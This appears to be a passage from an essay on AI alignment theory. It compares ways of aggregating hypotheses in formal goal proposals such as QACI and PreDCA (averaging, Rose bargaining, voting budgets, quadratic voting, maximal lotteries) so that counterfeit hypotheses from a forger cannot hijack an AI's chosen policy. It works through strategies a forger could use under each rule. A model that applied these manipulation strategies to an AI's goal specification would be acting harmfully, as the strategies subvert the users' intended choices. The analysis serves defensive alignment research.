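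Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher, developed Rose to repair an older method called the CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains that the CoCo value rewards people for inventing ways to hurt each other, even if they never use them. Under the CoCo value, two parties who can pay each other first work out what would happen in a fight, where each tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. They then agree on whatever produces the most in total and split the gain equally. Suppose one party acquires a weapon that costs nothing to use and that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid. Avoiding the fight now saves the victim $1,000, and each party gets half of that gain, so the victim pays $500.

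Diffractor argued that the weapon's owner would have no reason to choose that fight unless it expected the victim to bargain. At a fairer starting point, each party's plan would be the best reply to the other's, but many situations have several such points, and Diffractor had no principled way to choose among them.

Rose, short for random-order surplus extraction, instead decides at random who moves first. The first party chooses an action, knowing that the second will do whatever is best for itself unless somebody pays it to do otherwise. The first party can pay just enough to get the response with the highest total payoff, and keep the rest. For a given action, it can therefore extract

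highest total payoff after that action − most the second party could get on its own after that action.

The first party picks the action that maximizes this difference. The second party then proposes that they carry out the best joint plan, guarantees the first party the amount it could have extracted, and keeps the rest. Each party's Rose value is its average payoff over the two orders.

A weapon that costs the victim $1,000 whatever the victim does lowers both terms by $1,000, so their difference stays the same and the owner gains nothing. Conditional threats still work to some extent. If the weapon harms the victim after every response except surrender, it lowers what the victim could get alone without lowering the total that surrender would produce. The owner can then extract more, but the gain depends on what surrender is worth to the owner, not on how much the weapon hurts. If both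 sides perfect such threats, Diffractor expects the result to approach an even chance of each side getting its way. A forger would probably choose a conditional threat because it wants to change what the users write.

Rose would help with exaggeration as well as blackmail. When the parties can't pay each other, its solutions don't depend on the scale each side uses to report its preferences, so a genuine gap of 0.1 counts as much as a counterfeit gap of 1. If the genuine users and the forger are the only parties, A and B are the only options, and neither side would rather walk away, Rose chooses A or B with equal probability, whereas averaging would have chosen B with certainty.

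This calculation also shows a problem with putting Rose into QACI, which Leake and Persson don't discuss. The lottery would still give each party an equal chance if the counterfeits held only a thousandth of the weight, because Diffractor's method doesn't use weights. Someone would have to add them, perhaps by letting each party move first with a probability equal to its share. In the example, that would presumably give A a 70 percent chance. A formal goal also needs exactly one solution, but Rose can have several when the parties can't pay each other, and Diffractor hadn't proved that there is always at least one.

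### Extreme scores and voting budgets

Leake's list of open problems contains some simpler ideas, each only a phrase or two long. One is to give less weight to extreme ratings. Leake doesn't specify a rule, but suppose, for illustration, that a rating of 0.5 keeps its full weight, a rating of 0 or 1 loses all of it, and the weight falls evenly in between. The genuine ratings of 0.55 and 0.45 then keep 90 percent of their weight. The forger's ratings of 1 and 0 lose all their weight, but the forger can switch to 0.75 for B and 0.25 for A, which keep half. The genuine locations put A ahead by 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.063, and the counterfeits put B ahead by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075, so B wins.

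So B still wins, but only narrowly. The counterfeits now need about 26 percent of the weight, up from 9 percent. The drawback of this protection is that when users rate a catastrophic action 0, the rating no longer counts fully.

Leake also suggests giving each scoring function a limited amount of "votestuff" to distribute among the actions. This wouldn't change the example, since both sides already distribute exactly one unit between A and B. With many actions, this limit could help a forger. Users who consider a million commands equally good would give each a millionth of their votestuff, while a forger could put everything on one. The forger could then win with slightly more than a millionth of the weight. The users could avoid this by agreeing beforehand to put all their votestuff on one acceptable command, such as the first in alphabetical order. If they all picked the same one, the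 forger would again need more than half the weight.

A third suggestion resembles quadratic voting, where casting n votes for one option uses n² units of a voter's budget. One unit then gives one vote for a single command or a thousandth of a vote for each of a million commands. If users spread their budget that widely, a forger would need about a thousandth of the weight to outvote them, instead of a millionth. In the original example, however, splitting the budget 55 to 45 gives the genuine users 0.74 votes for A and 0.67 for B. That gap is smaller than before, and B wins by 0.77 to 0.52.

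### Letting hypotheses vote

Kosoy faced the same choice in her 2022 outline of PreDCA, after the step that discards suspicious hypotheses. She proposed either normalising the utility functions from the remaining hypotheses and adding them up, or choosing the AI's policy with a voting rule applied across those hypotheses.

She didn't say how to normalise the utility functions. A common method rescales each one so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. If A and B are the only policies, A now scores 1 and B scores 0 under the genuine hypotheses, and A wins by 0.7 to 0.3. But suppose there is a third policy, C, that scores 0 under every hypothesis. Under the genuine hypotheses, A and B are close together compared with C, so their rescaled scores are 1 and 0.82. B then wins by 0.87 to 0.70. A powerful AI will always have some terrible policy available, so this method may do little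 to widen the gap between the better ones.

In Kosoy's alternative, each hypothesis is a voter whose weight is proportional to its prior probability, and the vote produces a maximal lottery. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, credit maximal lotteries to Peter Fishburn, who proposed them in 1984. The voters rank the policies, and the method compares every pair. A policy that beats each of the others wins outright. If none does, the method chooses a policy at random, with probabilities that no other lottery would beat on average.

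In the example, hypotheses with 70 percent of the weight rank A above B, so A wins with certainty. This holds whether the genuine gap is 0.1 or a millionth, and however strongly the forger prefers B. Nearly identical policies don't split the vote, so users wouldn't have to agree on one of a million equivalent commands.

Counterfeits can still exploit disagreements among the genuine hypotheses. Suppose the voters rank three policies as follows:

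- Genuine hypotheses with a weight of 0.4 prefer A, then B, then C.
- Genuine hypotheses with a weight of 0.3 prefer C, then A, then B.
- Counterfeits with a weight of 0.3 prefer B, then C, then A.

Policy A beats policy B by 0.7 to 0.3, B beats policy C by the same margin, and C beats A by 0.6 to 0.4. No policy beats both of the others, so the method has to use a lottery. Brandl and colleagues explain that only some versions of the method take account of the size of each majority. Those versions give B a 20 percent chance here, and the others give it a one-in-three chance. The counterfeits create this cycle by ranking A last. If they had ranked A second, it would have won outright. But if every genuine hypothesis had ranked B last, B would have lost both comparisons and had no chance.

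Because a vote ignores the size of preferences, a forger also only has to find a harmful policy that enough genuine hypotheses mistakenly score slightly above the alternative. This can happen in PreDCA because genuine hypotheses may contain the same user but differ in what they predict a policy would do. Suppose a forger wants policy D to beat policy A. Genuine hypotheses with a total weight of 0.25 wrongly predict that D would be slightly better, and score D at 0.9 and A at 0.8. The other genuine hypotheses, with a total weight of 0.45, correctly predict that D would be a disaster, and score D at 0 and A at 0.8. The counterfeits hold the remaining 0.3 and score D at 1 and A at 0. D wins the vote by 0.55 to 0.45, but A would win an average by 0.560 to 0.525.

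### When counterfeits hold most of the weight

No rule that uses only the weights and the goals can protect the users if counterfeits hold most of the weight. Such a rule cannot distinguish genuine hypotheses from counterfeits, so if it lets genuine ones prevail with 70 percent of the weight, it also lets counterfeits prevail with 70 percent. Under averaging, for example, once p is above one half, counterfeits that all score B at 1 and everything else at 0 make B win whatever the genuine users write.

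A lottery that chooses each side's favourite with a probability equal to that side's weight would be gentler on the minority. Genuine users with 30 percent of the weight would keep a 30 percent chance of getting A. But counterfeits with 30 percent of the weight would also have a 30 percent chance of getting B, whereas a majority vote between the two sides would give them none.

The choice of rule also matters only when the two sides have fairly similar weights. Suppose there is one genuine and one counterfeit hypothesis, and each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight, as usual. With a genuine gap of 0.1, the counterfeit wins an average if its description is up to about 3 bits longer than the genuine one, but it wins a vote only if its description is shorter. Switching from averaging to voting therefore protects the users against counterfeits that are up to about 3 bits longer,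 or about 20 bits longer if the gap is a millionth. If Kosoy's theory failed to remove the 100-bit advantage that simulators might get from a shorter bridge rule, the counterfeits would win both the average and the vote, and a lottery by weight would give the genuine users a chance of about 1 in 10^30.
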